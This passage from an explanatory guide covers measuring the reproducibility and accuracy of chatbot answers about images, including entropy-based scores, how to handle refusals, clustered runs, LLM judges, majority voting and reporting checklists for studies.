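The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 1 if two tokens are equally likely. The score is $1 - \bar H/\log_2 k$, where $\bar H$ is the average entropy over all steps and runs.

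The framework has matching scores for reproducibility across prompts. For the semantic score, the team averaged the vectors for each prompt and compared the averages. For the internal score, they compared the average entropies.

The semantic scores are useful for long answers, but the internal ones need careful interpretation. Internal repeatability measures the model's uncertainty within each run, not the difference between runs. It can also be high when the most important token is uncertain. If an answer has nine certain tokens and one even choice between "benign" and "malignant", the average entropy is 0.1 and the score is 0.98, even though each diagnosis appears in about half of the runs. Comparing entropies between prompts can also miss a reversed answer, because a 90 per cent probability of "yes" under one prompt and a 90 per cent probability of "no" under another give the same entropy.

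Consistency didn't track accuracy, except with one of the five prompts, which asked for intuitive reasoning. With that prompt, GPT-4's correct diagnoses had higher internal repeatability than its wrong ones. Measuring internal repeatability requires token probabilities, so it can rarely be used in a chatbot app.

### Common errors in scoring

Dropping refusals and unusable replies makes a chatbot look better than it is. In the ultrasound study, GPT-4 also had to assign each of 295 masses to a risk category, and it gave no usable category for 12 of them. Zhang and colleagues counted these as wrong, which gave an accuracy of 52.9 per cent. Leaving them out would have raised it to 55.1 per cent. The distortion can be larger when a test compares conditions, because a chatbot may refuse more often under one of them. For repeatability, a refusal should count as a separate answer, so that "yes"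 followed by a refusal is a change.

Another error is to treat runs as if they were separate images. Ten photos with 20 runs each give 200 answers, but they are still only ten photos. In the programming study, the typical ICC between runs of the same problem was 0.744. At that value, 200 such answers tell the tester about as much about new photos as 13 independent answers would:

$$\frac{200}{1 + (20-1) \times 0.744} \approx 13$$

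Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs made confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set of problems. Resampling whole images, with all the runs of each image kept together, corrects the intervals for new images.

Language models used to judge the answers add errors of their own. Messing had three of them decide whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. Differences involving the judges made up 73 per cent of the variance of the average score, so a tester who used a single judge would have missed most of the uncertainty.

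A judge can score consistently and still score badly. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave identical scores. This made its reliability a perfect 1.000, as it would have been however poor the judge was. The researchers instead reworded the scoring instruction in three ways, which gives a more informative but imprecise figure. The tester still has to compare a sample of the judge's scores with human scores, and should hide from the judge which condition each answer came from.

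A chatbot can give consistent answers that are wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that scores on a text-only exam varied by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs. The models could still make systematic errors, such as misreading restrictive wording.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging several runs, or taking the most common answer, reduces random errors. The ultrasound study took a majority vote of the three runs. The grade differed between runs for 15.8 per cent of GPT-4's reports, but after the vote, 99.5 per cent of its reports were fully structured.

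The vote helped much less with errors that the runs shared. GPT-4's risk categories were still wrong or missing for almost half of the masses, and it put 45 of the 84 category 3 masses in category 4. The radiologists who set the correct categories had also seen the images, so some of these errors may come from missing information, which extra runs can't supply.

Voting can even lower accuracy, because it favours the most common answer whether or not that answer is correct. With the wording that gets the correct answer about the van, "yes", in 20 per cent of runs, a majority vote of three runs is right only about 10 per cent of the time.

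Averaging answers removes only the errors that differ between them. Combining the answers to the five wordings would help with the van, because four of the wordings usually get "yes". It would not help with the cheese sandwich, which Claude underestimated in every run, unless another wording or photo led to a different error. If the chatbot always misses a hidden layer of the sandwich, only new information can correct the estimate.

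### What a report must state

Many published studies leave out details needed to repeat the test. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. All named the model, but only 27.6 per cent gave its exact version, 35.8 per cent the date of use and 41.1 per cent the full prompts. The number of times the researchers asked each question appeared in 22.8 per cent, and 16.7 per cent mentioned temperature or similar settings. Of the 51 studies that repeated their questions, 28 analysed how well the answers agreed.

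Reporting did not improve in the months after a checklist for such studies appeared in July 2024, although many of the later papers were probably finished before their authors could use it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs for commercial models that change over time, so that the results can still be interpreted after the provider withdraws the model.

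A report on a reproducibility test with images should state:

- the image files with their checksums, pixel sizes and detail setting, and how the tester chose them
- the full text of every request, including any system prompt, stated opinion and user profile
- the provider's exact name for the model, whether that name is an alias or a snapshot, and whether the tester used the app or the API
- the dates and times of testing, any changes the provider announced during that period, and whether it guarantees a fixed version
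- the temperature, reasoning effort and other settings, or the fact that the tester couldn't control them
- the number of images, wordings, days and runs per combination, the order of the requests, and whether each run had a new conversation with memory off
- the rule for deciding that two answers are the same, and the number of refusals and unusable replies in each condition
- who or what scored the answers, and how well those scores matched human scores
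- the variation between identical requests, next to every effect of a changed condition
- the plain agreement rate beside any corrected score, with a confidence interval and a statement of whether it applies to these images or to new ones
- accuracy, separately from consistency
- where readers can find the log with one row for every run
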